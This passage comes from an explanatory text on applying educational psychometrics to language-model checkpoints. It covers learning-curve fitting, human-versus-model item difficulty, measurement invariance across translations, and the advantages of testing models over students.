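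| Checkpoints included | Run A, gain per 10 billion tokens | Run B, gain per 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion tokens | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 80 billion tokens | 0.40 | 0.44 |

A appears to learn 50% faster than B with the short series but slightly slower with the long one, because A has levelled off for most of the long series, which flattens its line.

The spacing of checkpoints matters for the same reason. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps until step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps until step 400,000. This is sensible for following early changes, but it puts about 42% of the checkpoints in the first eighth of training. A line fitted with equal weight on every checkpoint would mostly describe that early period.

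Researchers should use a curve that can level off, compare runs over the same stretch of training, and check whether their conclusions still hold when the length of the checkpoint series and the spacing between checkpoints change. This is easier than with students, since a checkpoint series doesn't end when the model masters a skill unless the researchers stop testing that skill.

### Whether people and models need the same skills

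A list of skills written for people may not fit a model that solves the items differently. One sign of this would be that items hard for people are easy for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, estimated how hard the questions in four exams were for 21 language models and compared this with the difficulty for human test-takers:

| Exam | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
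|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% |

These correlations are low, but they may exaggerate the difference. Nearly all the models solved the same questions, about three quarters of the medical set, so their results give little information for ranking those questions by difficulty. Early checkpoints, which fail more often, might give a fairer comparison.

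Other studies also find partial agreement. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), the probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated with human success at 0.32 to 0.56 on the best-matching set of reading questions. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), how well models preserve the human order of difficulty varies widely between subjects and tests. Agreement can be high for some language tasks. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used "garden path" sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first interpretation. Models did poorly on the same types of sentence as people did, and an OLMo model became more like people in this respect during training. That comparison covered only six types of sentence.

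Difficulty is only indirect evidence about skills. Two groups could use the same skill on an item, but one could still find it harder for another reason, such as unfamiliar words. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) describes a more direct test. It groups items that the same test-takers tend to get right or wrong together, then checks whether people's and models' answers produce similar groups. This comparison is more useful because a Q-matrix also groups items.

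### Measurement invariance

An item has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of a skill have the same chance of success on it, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores may come from the item instead of the skill. Suppose students and checkpoints answer three questions about the radius of a circle:

| Item | Students | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A plate has an area of 300 cm². Find its radius. | 70% | 50% |
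| A pond has an area of 80 m². Find its radius. | 70% | 50% |
| A circle has an area of 25π cm². Find its radius. | 70% | 90% |

The first two items suggest that the checkpoints are worse at finding a radius. That alone doesn't violate measurement invariance, because the groups may differ in skill. But the third item is just as hard as the others for students, so checkpoints at this skill level should also get it right about 50% of the time. They may do better because 25π is a common textbook example whose answer they have memorized. Averaging the three items would shrink the apparent gap from 20 percentage points to 7.

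This conclusion assumes that the first two items are fair. If only the third were fair, the checkpoints would be better than the students, and the first two items would be biased against the checkpoints. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone which items are fair, so they choose anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups, and compare the remaining items with those.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used the answers of just over 100 models to test whether the properties of benchmark items stay stable under translation. Difficulty was the most stable property, but its rank correlation between pairs of languages averaged only about 0.5. Discrimination, or how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, had a correlation of about 0.1.

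The researchers then used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty as anchors. Of the remaining items, 48% in a mathematics benchmark and 32% in a general knowledge benchmark were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. If none of the anchors shifted, that is about 36% and 24% of all items. Even a translated mathematics problem may therefore not measure quite the same thing as the original, although the same models answer both.

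Researchers should treat a skill list written for human learners as a first draft and revise it using models' answers. They can then test for measurement invariance across model families and between early and late checkpoints. An item that behaves differently across groups may need a separate difficulty for each group, or a different row in the Q-matrix if the groups solve it in different ways.

### What is easier with models

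A student who sees the same question twice may remember it, but a checkpoint can answer it 100 times with no memory of earlier attempts. If it is right 90 times, researchers know its chance of success on that item to within a few percentage points. With students, they usually have to infer slip and guess probabilities from single answers to many items. Repetition doesn't reveal every kind of slip, though, because a model that has the skill could still misread the question all 100 times.

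The order of test items doesn't matter for a language model, since each item can start a new conversation. Researchers can give every checkpoint the full test, whereas a tutor usually chooses questions based on how well the student is doing. If researchers later think of a new skill to test, they can also go back to an old checkpoint, but they can't test a student as they were a year ago.

Copies of a checkpoint start out identical, so they also make a better control group than people can. With students, researchers have to compare different people and rely on random assignment to balance the groups.

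Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of a skill that its answers don't yet show. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studied how an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters finds a fact stated earlier in a text. After 17 billion tokens of training, the model chose the right one of four answers 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing. But a simple pattern based on the order in which the text mentioned things already explained 29% of the variation in the internal activity the researchers measured. Part of the structure the model would later use seems to have been in place before it could do the task.
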